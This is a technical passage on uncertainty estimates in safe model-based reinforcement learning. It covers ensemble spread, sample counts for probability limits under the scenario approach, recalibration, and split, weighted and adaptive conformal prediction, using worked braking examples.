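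Choosing a random member at each step makes simulated paths spread more widely than real ones, because each choice adds the members' disagreement to the environment's noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per step and the members' predictions also have a standard deviation of 1. After 100 steps, real paths have a standard deviation of 10 and simulated ones about 14. This could not happen in the quadruped tests that fed the average prediction back to every member, because the members' disagreement never entered the rollout. The same ensemble could therefore look overconfident or underconfident depending on how the rollout is generated.

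Frauenknecht and colleagues' remedy, Infoprop, treats the ensemble members as noisy observations of the same true distribution. It combines their predictions into one estimate, simulates with that estimate, and ends the rollout once the accumulated uncertainty is too high. On the random walk, the simulated paths closely matched the real ones. Infoprop assumes the ensemble is unbiased inside the certain set, so it does not correct errors that all members share.

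Frauenknecht and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty indicates model error if the networks have enough capacity. Their evidence is a set of maps from an earlier study, in which uncertainty and error are both low near the training data and high away from it. The maps look alike, but no correlation or coverage rate is given. The capacity condition also rules out model inadequacy by assumption.

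The way Infoprop scores uncertainty has a limit of its own. In one dimension, with predicted noise variance $v$ and spread $\sigma_n$, the score depends on the variance

$$\frac{v\,\sigma_n^2}{v + \sigma_n^2},$$

which can never exceed $v$. In the braking example, with noise of 0.6 metres and a spread of 0.87 metres, the corresponding standard deviation is 0.49 metres. If the spread rose to 10 metres, it would rise only to 0.60. If the networks predicted noise of just 0.06 metres, it would be 0.06 metres, even with the original spread. A fixed threshold on this score could therefore miss large disagreement in places where the networks predict little noise.

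A small unicycle robot trained with Infoprop on 11 minutes of real-world data outperformed a conventional planning controller in a race. Dyna-SAuR uses Infoprop to define its certain set, and Eisele and colleagues found no one-step error above 0.01 in that set when they checked it on the cart task. Frauenknecht and colleagues consider uncertainty underexplored in models that work from images and expect it to behave differently there.

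## How many models and test episodes a probability limit needs

The ensemble that Singh tested had a spread far smaller than its errors. Even if an ensemble's members were independent draws from the true posterior over dynamics, five members would be too few to support a claim that the probability of a violation is at most 1%.

### Five draws without a violation

The fraction of five members that predict a violation moves in steps of 20%, so it cannot take any value between 0 and 20%. A fraction of 0 is compatible with a wide range of posterior probabilities. If models that predict a violation have posterior probability $p$, then $B$ independent draws contain none of them with probability $(1-p)^B$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this falls to 5%:

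$$p_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/B}.$$

For five draws the limit is 45%. To bring it down to 1%, engineers need 299 draws, none of which predicts a violation.

One predicted violation among five members hardly narrows the range of plausible safety probabilities. In the earlier example, one of the five predicted a cost above the budget, so the estimated probability that the policy was safe was 80%. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, the posterior probability of safety could be anywhere from 34% to 99%.

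The worst-member rule has the same problem. The one-in-six chance that the truth exceeds all five predictions falls to 1% only with 99 members. But that probability is an average over ensembles, and a particular ensemble may contain five low predictions. The largest of five lies below the true 99th percentile in $0.99^5$, or 95%, of ensembles. To be 95% confident that at most 1% of the posterior lies above their ensemble's largest prediction, engineers again need 299 members.

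### What a Gaussian fit adds

A distribution fitted to the ensemble's predictions can extend beyond the largest one. If the posterior over stopping distances is normal, its 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. In the braking example, the five members' predictions have a mean of 19.4 metres and a sample standard deviation of 0.98 metres, which gives a limit of 21.7 metres.

This treats the estimated mean and standard deviation as exact. With five draws from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, or from 0.59 to 2.8 metres here. Student's t-distribution allows for this uncertainty. A new draw stays below

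$$\bar\mu + t_{0.99}\, s\,\sqrt{1 + 1/B}$$

with probability 99%, where $s$ is the estimated standard deviation and $t_{0.99}$ is 3.75 for five draws. The multiplier is therefore about 4.1 instead of 2.33.

That 99% is again an average over possible ensembles. The multiplier must be about 5.7 to give 95% confidence that at least 99% of the posterior lies below the limit. Cantelli's inequality does not assume normality. It bounds the probability of exceeding the mean by $c$ standard deviations at $1/(1+c^2)$, which is 1% when $c$ is 9.95.

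| Limit on the stopping distance, intended to hold with 99% probability | Multiplier | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, estimates treated as exact | 2.33 | 21.7 m |
| Normal, averaged over possible ensembles | 4.1 | 23.4 m |
| Normal, with 95% confidence in this ensemble | 5.7 | 25.0 m |
| Any distribution, estimates treated as exact | 9.95 | 29.1 m |

With the obstacle at 21 metres, none of the five ensemble members predicts a collision. Treating the estimated mean and standard deviation as exact, a normal distribution gives a collision probability of 5%, while the t-distribution gives 10%. All three results come from the same five predictions and leave out noise in the environment.

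Five predictions are too few to check whether the normal distribution is right. Suppose 2% of the posterior consists of models in which the brakes are weak and the car needs 30 metres. Five draws miss all of these models 90% of the time. The five predictions could then fit a normal distribution well, but a limit of 23.4 metres would have a failure probability of at least 2% instead of 1%.

A Gaussian tail formula may also add nothing beyond a choice of penalty weight. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) train five cost critics and penalise the expected amount by which a Gaussian cost would exceed the critics' mean plus about 1.8 times their spread. They show that this amount is always 0.0145 times the spread, so the confidence level, extra margin and penalty coefficient all adjust one number, the weight on the spread.

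Under the Gaussian fit, 3.6% of the critics' predictions lie above that level, and Cantelli's inequality allows up to 24%. With five critics, the actual share above it is either 0 or 20%. Hou and colleagues state that both probabilities describe the critics' outputs and do not limit the probability of a violation in the environment.

### A thousand members with a shared error

Real ensemble members are not independent draws from the true posterior. Each member's error is again $m + \varepsilon_b$, where all members share $m$. The worst-member rule fails to cover the true value when $m$ puts every prediction on the same side of it.

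If $m$ and the $\varepsilon_b$ are independent and normal with mean zero and the same standard deviation, the truth lies above all $B$ predictions with probability $1/(B+1)$, as it does for posterior draws. So the ideal case includes a shared error no larger than the typical difference between a member and the average. The table compares this case with one in which the shared error is three times as large.

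| Members | Truth exceeds every prediction, shared error equal to individual error | Shared error three times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | about 35% |
| 100 | 1.0% | about 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 14% |

Going from 5 members to 1,000 improves the first figure by a factor of 167 and the second by about 2.5. The second figure improves only because the largest prediction rises slowly as members are added, while the error they share stays the same. The car needs 30 metres on the wet road, but the largest of 1,000 dry-road predictions would typically be about 22.6 metres.

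### The scenario approach

The scenario approach is a theory from control engineering of how many sampled cases a design needs. Suppose an engineer wants to choose a vector $\theta$ of $k$ design variables, such as controller gains, to minimise a cost while satisfying a constraint $g(\theta, z) \le 0$ for nearly all values of an uncertain quantity $z$. The engineer draws $N$ independent values of $z$, called scenarios, and finds the lowest-cost $\theta$ that satisfies the constraint in all of them. The violation probability of this $\theta$ is the probability that it breaks the constraint for a newly drawn $z$.

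With one design variable, this can reduce to the worst-member rule. For example, if $\theta$ is the distance at which a car starts to brake and each scenario is a stopping distance, the shortest acceptable $\theta$ is the longest of the $N$ stopping distances.

*A new bound on the generalization rate of sampled convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2004) proves a bound for any number $k$ of variables, provided the objective is linear and the constraint is convex in $\theta$. The proof relies on the fact that at most $k$ scenarios determine the solution of a convex problem, so deleting the others would not change it.

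Take any $k$ scenarios and the design they produce, and suppose its violation probability is above the limit $\xi$. This design can be the final one only if it also satisfies the other $N-k$ scenarios. Since those are independent draws, that happens with probability below $(1-\xi)^{N-k}$. Adding this up over every choice of $k$ scenarios gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{violation probability} > \xi) < \binom{N}{k}(1-\xi)^{N-k}.$$

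Later work sharpened the result. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give the condition

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{N}{i}\xi^i(1-\xi)^{N-i} \le \delta,$$

which ensures that the violation probability is at most $\xi$ with confidence $1-\delta$. A simpler sufficient condition is $N \ge \frac{2}{\xi}\big(\ln\frac1\delta + k\big)$. The first condition is exact for some problems, so nobody can improve it without using more information about the problem. For one variable it becomes $(1-\xi)^N \le \delta$, the same calculation that gave 299 draws.

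| Design variables | Scenarios needed for a 1% limit with 95% confidence | Limit that five scenarios support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 45% |
| 2 | 473 | 66% |
| 5 | 913 | 99% |
| 8 | 1,312 | None |

Higher confidence requires relatively few extra scenarios because the failure probability $\delta$ appears only in a logarithm. Campi and colleagues designed a controller with three variables, including the bound on its worst performance, and used 5,206 scenarios for a 1% limit with $\delta = 10^{-10}$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and the same limit, the simple formula gives 1,200.

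The bound can be conservative. In a stabilisation problem with six variables, Calafiore and Campi's formula required 5,170 scenarios for a 1% limit. They tested the resulting controller on 6 million new samples and estimated a violation probability of about 0.001%. Such a test is easy when engineers can draw a new scenario in a fraction of a second, but with an ensemble, each new scenario requires another training run.

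### Five thousand rollouts from five models

Counting each simulated rollout as a scenario can make the limit on the probability of a crash far too low, because rollouts in the same ensemble member all depend on one draw from the posterior. Suppose that a plan always ends in a crash in models that make up 3% of the posterior, and never does in the others. The probability that five independent members all come from the safe 97% is 86%. Simulating a rollout takes much less computation than training a network, so engineers could run 1,000 noisy rollouts in each member and see 5,000 safe outcomes. Treating these as independent draws would give an upper limit of 0.06% on the probability of a crash, although it is really 3%.

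The extra rollouts measure each member's aleatoric noise more accurately, but all 1,000 rollouts of one member share the same dynamics. In Calafiore and Campi's proof, the scenarios that do not determine the design serve as new tests of it. A rollout from a model the planner has already used tests the plan only against new noise. Drawing a random member at every step would make the rollouts look more varied but would not add any new models.

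The theory has other conditions that safe reinforcement learning rarely meets. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) lists convexity, feasibility for every possible sample and a unique solution. The cost that a neural network predicts for a plan is not convex in the plan's actions. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extend the theory to non-convex problems and to decisions that do not come from optimisation, but the samples must still be independent and come from the right distribution. The standard results assume that engineers know the distribution of scenarios, and *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (2024) covers the case where they do not.

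A separate test doesn't require convexity, and the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on $k$. *Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2017) alternates between designing on one set of scenarios and checking the result on another. With an ensemble, engineers would choose a policy using five members and then check it on 299 newly trained ones, whatever the size of the policy network. If none of the new members predicted a violation, the engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of training runs produce a model that predicts one.

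This result describes the training runs, and it applies to the environment only if training samples from the correct posterior. No number of runs can establish that it does.

### Experiments with ensemble size

The counts above suggest that five members are far too few, yet experiments in safe reinforcement learning often find little benefit from more. These experiments measure how well the trained policy performs, not how often the true value exceeds a bound. Several also vary the number of cost critics rather than dynamics models. Critics learn the total future cost directly, so their disagreement is not a one-step error that accumulates over a rollout.

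*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) uses a single dynamics network with ensembles for cost and future cost. One head (one copy of the cost output) did worse than several, but very large ensembles brought no significant improvement. The final method averages five heads. Using the highest of the heads' estimates as the training target for future cost made the cost estimates too high and worsened the policy, while using the lowest led to dangerous violations. In a separate comparison for the policy update, the highest estimate was safer than the average overall, but on two tasks it reduced reward without improving safety.

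McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of critics in two algorithms, WCSAC and their own ORAC. Both limit conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst episodes. The table gives the average cost of the worst half of episodes on a navigation task with a limit of 10, along with the standard deviation between training runs.

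| Cost critics | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5 ± 4.0 | 9.9 ± 4.6 |
| 3 | 10.8 ± 4.0 | 14.6 ± 4.0 |
| 5 | 11.9 ± 2.8 | 9.6 ± 3.5 |
| 8 | 16.0 ± 14.5 | 14.1 ± 5.2 |

There is no steady trend, and most settings had only four training runs, so chance could explain much of the variation. While exploring, ORAC also subtracts the spread from predicted cost to encourage the agent to try uncertain actions, whereas a safety penalty would add it. Its results are therefore poor evidence about how many members a cautious bound needs.

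Hou and colleagues compared 1, 3, 5 and 10 critics on a task in which a robot pushes a box. The highest average cost per step among 20 test episodes, averaged over five training runs, was 1.28, 0.67, 0.52 and 0.52, respectively. With one critic there is no disagreement to penalize, so the 1.28 is effectively a result without the penalty. But the standard deviation between runs was 1.60 with one critic and about 0.5 with five or ten, so even the difference between one critic and several is uncertain.

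Other measurements by Hou and colleagues suggest why extra critics might not help. Disagreement among the critics had a rank correlation of −0.03 with their actual errors, indistinguishable from zero. Disagreement did respond to missing data, though. When the researchers removed a region from the training data, disagreement was higher inside the region than outside it in 75% of comparisons, versus 59% when they removed the same amount of data at random. The critics' predictions had an average correlation of 0.92 with one another, but accurate critics would also agree closely, so this figure does not show how much error they share.

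For ensembles of dynamics models, five members were sufficient for reward in the PETS experiments, and Lu and colleagues found that ensemble size had no consistent effect on the ranking of errors. These results justify five members as a practical choice for training a policy, but not for estimating a 1% probability.

### Clean test episodes

Tests on real episodes don't depend on whether a model is right, but the same calculation applies. If a fixed policy completes $n$ independent episodes without a violation, the 95% upper limit on its violation rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ for large $n$. A limit of 1% requires 299 episodes without a violation, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. A 1% limit requires 473 episodes in total if one violation occurs, and 628 if two occur. Engineers have to choose the number of episodes in advance or correct for stopping early, because otherwise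 they could keep testing until the result happened to be favorable.

Choosing among policies causes a similar problem. A policy with a violation rate just above 1% passes a test of 299 episodes about 5% of the time. If engineers test 20 such policies, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes and they deploy it.

The tests counted toward a limit must be independent and must match the policy and conditions the limit is meant to cover. Time steps from one episode are not independent, so a thousand of them do not count as a thousand tests. Episodes recorded during learning come from a series of different policies. If none contains a violation, they put an upper limit on the average violation rate of those policies, but not on the rate of the latest one. Similarly, tests on dry roads give a limit only for driving on dry roads.

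SOOPER's guarantee applies to whole learning runs, and Wendl and colleagues had five per task. If all five runs are safe, the upper limit on the share of unsafe runs is 45%, the same as for five ensemble members. It would take 59 runs, all of them safe, to support a limit of 5%. Testing each policy on more trajectories would make the judgment of whether each run was safe more reliable, but 59 runs would still be needed.

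### Average costs and the worst episodes

An average over a batch of episodes can hide a violation rate well above the permitted one. McCarthy and colleagues use a maze with a long path that always costs 4 and a short path that costs 2 unless a guard appears, which happens 10% of the time and raises the cost to 20. The average cost of the short path is 3.8, which is within the limit of 5, but one episode in ten costs four times the limit. In 12% of 20-episode tests of the short path, the guard would never appear and the average cost would be exactly 2.

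Hou and colleagues trained 175 policies with seven algorithms and tested each on 20 episodes. They report the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, which for 20 episodes is the cost of the worst one. For 18 policies, the average cost was within budget but the highest-cost episode was not. A policy that stays within budget in all 20 episodes could still exceed it in up to 14% of episodes, at 95% confidence. The highest cost in 20 episodes falls below the true 95th percentile 36% of the time, so a test of this size often understates the tail.

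Rare, high-cost episodes can also distort the average. Suppose an episode can cost up to 1,000, the budget is 10, and a policy incurs a cost of 1,000 in 2% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Its expected cost is 20, twice the budget, but a test of 128 episodes has a 7.5% chance of recording no cost. Without further assumptions about the distribution of costs, 128 episodes with zero cost show only that the expected cost is below about 23, at 95% confidence. Engineers can tighten this bound if they know that a single episode's maximum cost is below 1,000, for instance because the agent always brakes after its first collision.

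## Recalibrating the spread and conformal prediction

Engineers can use real episodes to correct a model's uncertainty estimates as well as to test a finished policy. They compare the model's predictions with outcomes from outside the training data, then widen or narrow its prediction intervals to match the observed errors. This can work even if the ensemble approximates a posterior poorly, provided those outcomes resemble the ones the agent will meet later.

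### Matching stated probabilities to observed frequencies

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) introduced the recalibration method that Wendl and colleagues cite in support of the well-calibrated condition. The method takes any model that predicts a full probability distribution, counts how often recorded outcomes fall below each predicted quantile, and fits an increasing function that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below their predicted 95% quantiles, the corrected model treats those quantiles as 80% quantiles.

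In the braking example, the ensemble's combined prediction has a mean of 19.4 metres and a standard deviation of 1.06 metres, including noise. Under a normal distribution, its 95% quantile is 21.1 metres. The correction would relabel this distance as the 80% limit. If 95 of the 100 outcomes fell below their predicted 99.9% quantiles, the new 95% limit would be 22.7 metres.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested recalibration on eight regression datasets. On all eight, it reduced the calibration error of an approximate Bayesian network to below that of an uncorrected ensemble of five networks. They did not recalibrate the ensemble. They fitted the correction to the training data and saw no significant overfitting, although they recommend a separate calibration set. If an ensemble fits its training data closely, fitting the correction to the same data could leave the intervals much too narrow.

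Recalibration produces calibrated forecasts given enough independent data from the same distribution. But it applies the same function to every forecast, so if the original forecasts for a dry road and a wet road are identical, the recalibrated ones will be too.

### Recalibration inside the learning loop

Malik and colleagues added recalibration to model-based reinforcement learning. After each round of experience, the agent splits all its data into a training set and a calibration set. It trains the dynamics model on the first, fits the correction on the second, and plans with the corrected model.

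They applied it to a version of PETS that fits a single Gaussian to all the particles at every step and resamples from it. On half-cheetah, the corrected version came close to the best known reward after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the leading method needed at the time. On two other control tasks, it did at least as well as the uncorrected version.

They also tested an agent that orders perishable goods for a shop and loses reward for both waste and unmet demand. Recalibration reduced the total loss by 18%, from 20,506 to 16,793 units. Unmet demand fell from 17,358 to 9,327 units, but waste rose from 3,148 to 7,466. The agent had no separate limit on waste, so this increase was not a failure, but it shows that better calibration can raise one kind of loss while reducing the total. None of the tasks had a safety constraint.

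The correction for the control tasks treats each state dimension separately, so 95% coverage in each of 17 dimensions would give only 42% joint coverage if the errors were independent.

### One scale factor, fitted after averaging

A simpler repair is to multiply all the model's uncertainty by one number. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) did this for an ensemble of five networks in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. After each episode, they set aside 10% of the data and searched between 0.01 and 100 for the factor with the lowest calibration error. They also used the same 10% to decide when to stop training, so it was not a fully independent check. Singh extends this idea to long predictions by using a separate factor for each horizon.

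Curi, Bogunovic and Krause assume the well-calibrated condition in their theory but set $\beta$ to 1 in their experiments. Even if the scaled spread were exactly the standard deviation of normally distributed errors, about a third of the errors would exceed the resulting bound.

Engineers should fit the recalibration factor to the ensemble's combined prediction, because averaging calibrated members produces an underconfident prediction. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) compared calibrating before and after averaging, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. Calibrating each network reduced its average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.8% to 2.1%, but averaging the calibrated networks raised the gap to 13.2%. Averaging first and then calibrating gave a gap of 3.4%.

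A single factor is also a compromise between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In another experiment, Rahaman and Thiery found that overconfidence grew with distance from the training images. But the correction can still work under some shifts. On images with added noise, averaging and then calibrating gave a gap of 1.7%, compared with 15.1% for the uncorrected ensemble.

Wu and Gales fit a separate factor for each region of the predictions. Engineers could similarly fit one factor for the open track and another for states beside the obstacle, if they had enough outcomes from both.

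### Split conformal prediction

Recalibration becomes exact only with unlimited data. Split conformal prediction gives a coverage guarantee for any number of calibration episodes, whatever the model. To apply it to braking, engineers first train the ensemble, then record $n$ new braking manoeuvres. Each manoeuvre gets a score, its error divided by the ensemble's spread:

$$z_i = \frac{|y_i - \mu_n(x_i)|}{\sigma_n(x_i)},$$

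where $x_i$ describes the situation and $y_i$ is the true stopping distance. For a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the engineers sort the scores and take the one with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If this score is $\hat q$, then

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|y_{\text{new}} - \mu_n(x_{\text{new}})| \le \hat q\,\sigma_n(x_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Suppose nine manoeuvres give scores of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.7, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.4. For 90% coverage, $k = 9$ and $\hat q = 3.4$. The limit in the original example is then $19.4 + 3.4 \times 0.87 = 22.4$ metres, so the planner rejects the manoeuvre with the obstacle at 21 metres. For 95% coverage, $k$ would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so there is no finite limit. Nineteen episodes are enough for a finite limit, which then uses the largest of the 19 scores.

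The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new episodes would not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores, so it exceeds the other nine with probability at most 10%.

This is the same arithmetic as for the worst ensemble member, but the scores come from real outcomes, so they include errors that all the networks share. If the spread were ten times too small everywhere, the scores would be ten times as large and the limit would stay the same. If the spread ranks errors badly, the intervals are wider than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. Where the spread is zero but the error is not, the score is infinite, so engineers would normally add a small constant to the spread before dividing.

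Conformal prediction's coverage probability averages over the choice of calibration episodes as well as the new episode. With nine calibration episodes, 39% of calibration sets give a limit that covers less than 90% of new episodes. To be 95% confident that a particular limit covers at least 90% of new episodes, engineers need 29 calibration episodes.

A conformal limit suits a chance constraint better than it suits a safety budget, because it does not restrict how far episodes can exceed the limit.

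### Why steps do not count as episodes

Nine episodes of 100 steps contain 900 prediction errors, but treating them as 900 separate samples can make the coverage claim badly wrong. Suppose the floor is wet in 10% of episodes, and every score is above 5 in a wet episode and below 2 in a dry one. There is a 39% chance that all nine calibration episodes are dry. The largest of the 900 scores is then below 2, and the formula would give it a nominal coverage of 99.9%, even though it fails at every step of the 10% of episodes that are wet.

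Treating each episode as one sample avoids this, because the nine episodes then support a claim of at most 90% coverage. An episode's score can be its largest error relative to the spread, $\max_t z_t$. A limit on this score holds for every step of the trajectory at once, provided the scores measure the kind of prediction that the planner uses. A limit computed from one-step predictions would not cover a 25-step rollout.

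The alternative is to set a separate limit for each step and apply a union bound, which adds up the probabilities of a miss at each step. To cover all 25 steps with 95% probability, each step needs 99.8% coverage. The table gives the smallest number of calibration episodes that produces a finite limit.

| Coverage of the whole trajectory | Joint score | Joint score, with 95% confidence in this calibration set | Union bound over 25 steps |
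|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 | 249 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 | 499 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 | 2,499 |

### Certifying a fixed policy

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches to certify policies. Its method, ReCORS, trains a policy and a single dynamics network. To test a policy, it draws a region around the predicted state at each future step. The regions are wide enough that the whole true trajectory should stay inside them with 90% probability. A starting state passes if none of the regions contains an unsafe state.

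They used 1,000 calibration trajectories, 100 of them to choose the joint score's weights, which set how much an error counts at each step. Dividing each error by an ensemble's spread would be another way to weight it. The joint score and the union bound gave nearly the same results in most tasks, and the union bound did better on one drone task. With 1,000 trajectories, though, a 90% union bound cannot give finite limits for more than 100 steps.

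If $V$ of $N$ new starting states pass, their theorem puts the probability of a safe episode at no less than

$$\left(\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

With their settings of $N = 2{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is only 83% even if every starting state passes, so these settings could not support a 1% limit on violations.

The theorem also assumes 90% coverage from every fixed starting state, whereas split conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states, so the misses could be concentrated among the states that pass. Subtracting the 10% miss rate from the share of states that pass avoids this assumption. If at least 97% of starting states pass, at least 87% of episodes both start from such a state and stay inside their regions. If only half pass, subtraction gives 40%, while the theorem's formula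 gives up to 43%.

ReCORS obtained strong certificates compared with five other safe learning methods on seven simulated tasks. On the cart-pole task, it guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, while no other method had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Two of the other methods matched it on some drone tasks, but only because their drones learned to stay almost still. In longer test runs, policies trained with ReCORS had very few violations.

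All the policies went through the same kind of conformal check, so the comparison shows that ReCORS trains policies that are easier to certify, but not how many violations the conformal margin prevents. Measuring that would require running the same planner with and without the margin and counting the violations.

### When the policy changes

Calibration episodes from one policy are not exchangeable with episodes from the next. Even acting on a new limit changes the policy and therefore the states it visits, as when a car starts braking earlier.

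If the distributions of episodes under the old and new policies differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, coverage falls by at most $\varepsilon$. But small differences at each step add up over an episode. If an update changes the action probabilities by 0.1% at each step, the distributions of 100-step episodes can differ by up to 10%, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to 85%.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change in the distribution of episodes by weighting each calibration episode by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It assigns the new episode's weight to an infinite score. Suppose 10% of the old episodes pass close to the obstacle but 50% of the new ones will. Each close episode then has a weight of 5, and each of the others about 0.56. For a new close episode to have a finite 90% limit, the calibration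 weights must add up to at least 45. Since the average weight is 1, this takes about 45 episodes, instead of the nine needed without weighting.

The guarantee holds if the weights are correct. For complete trajectories, engineers can calculate them without knowing the dynamics, because the transition probabilities cancel:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

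But these products can become very large. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each action over 100 steps, the weight is about 13,800, and a finite 90% limit requires about 124,000 calibration episodes. If the new policy takes actions that the old one never took, no weighting can correct for the difference. The weights are also valid only if the dynamics stay the same, so they do not correct for a road that has become wet.

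### Adjusting the margin while acting

Adaptive conformal inference changes the permitted miss rate as errors arrive. If $\alpha$ is the target rate and $e_k$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, the update with step size $\eta$ is

$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k + \eta(\alpha - e_k).$$

With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers $\alpha_k$ by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the next interval. Each success raises it by 0.5 points. Adding up the updates over $K$ steps gives

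$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{K+1}}{\eta K}.$$

If the algorithm uses an infinitely wide interval whenever $\alpha_k$ is zero or below, $\alpha_k$ never falls below $-\eta$. If $\alpha_k$ starts at 10%, the miss rate over 1,000 steps is therefore at most 10.3%, even if the policy and the environment change.

Like the feedback on CAP's penalty weight, this limits only an average, so the misses could all occur beside the obstacle. When the interval is infinitely wide, no action passes the check, so the agent also needs a fallback.

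Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, use the rule during learning, with a barrier function $h$ that is at least zero in safe states. Their controller requires $h$ to keep at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of its value at each step. If $h$ is the distance to an obstacle, currently 5 metres, and $\gamma = 0.2$, the next distance must be at least 4 metres. A predicted distance of 4.3 metres meets this condition with 0.3 metres to spare. The conformal margin is calculated from past errors in predicting this condition. The controller accepts the action if the margin is 0.2 metres and rejects it if the margin is 0.4 metres.

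Because errors are measured in the safety condition itself, errors irrelevant to that condition do not widen the margin. The model is an approximate Gaussian process, but the same check would work with an ensemble. Zhou and colleagues state that the condition holds with probability $1-\alpha$ at a given step. This requires exchangeable errors, which they acknowledge time-series data may not provide. The update rule alone guarantees only the long-run average. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) applies the adaptive approach to runtime assurance, which monitors a controller while it operates.

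### Recalibrating after every update

Collecting new calibration episodes after each policy update restores exchangeability. Nineteen episodes give 95% coverage for the current policy, but the agent has to run them without that guarantee. Over 100 updates, this adds up to 1,900 episodes, and each update still allows a 5% miss rate. If the agent then trains against the new limits, its policy changes and it needs another set of calibration episodes.

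Malik and colleagues' procedure avoids this burden by drawing its calibration set from all the data collected so far. Those data come from a mixture of past policies, so coverage is not guaranteed for the next policy.

With a fixed fallback policy, such as the one in SOOPER, engineers could instead collect the calibration episodes before learning begins and score each one by how far its true cost exceeds the predicted cost. But the resulting coverage would be an average over the starting states they chose, and the exploring policy might hand over control mostly in the most dangerous states, where coverage could be lower.
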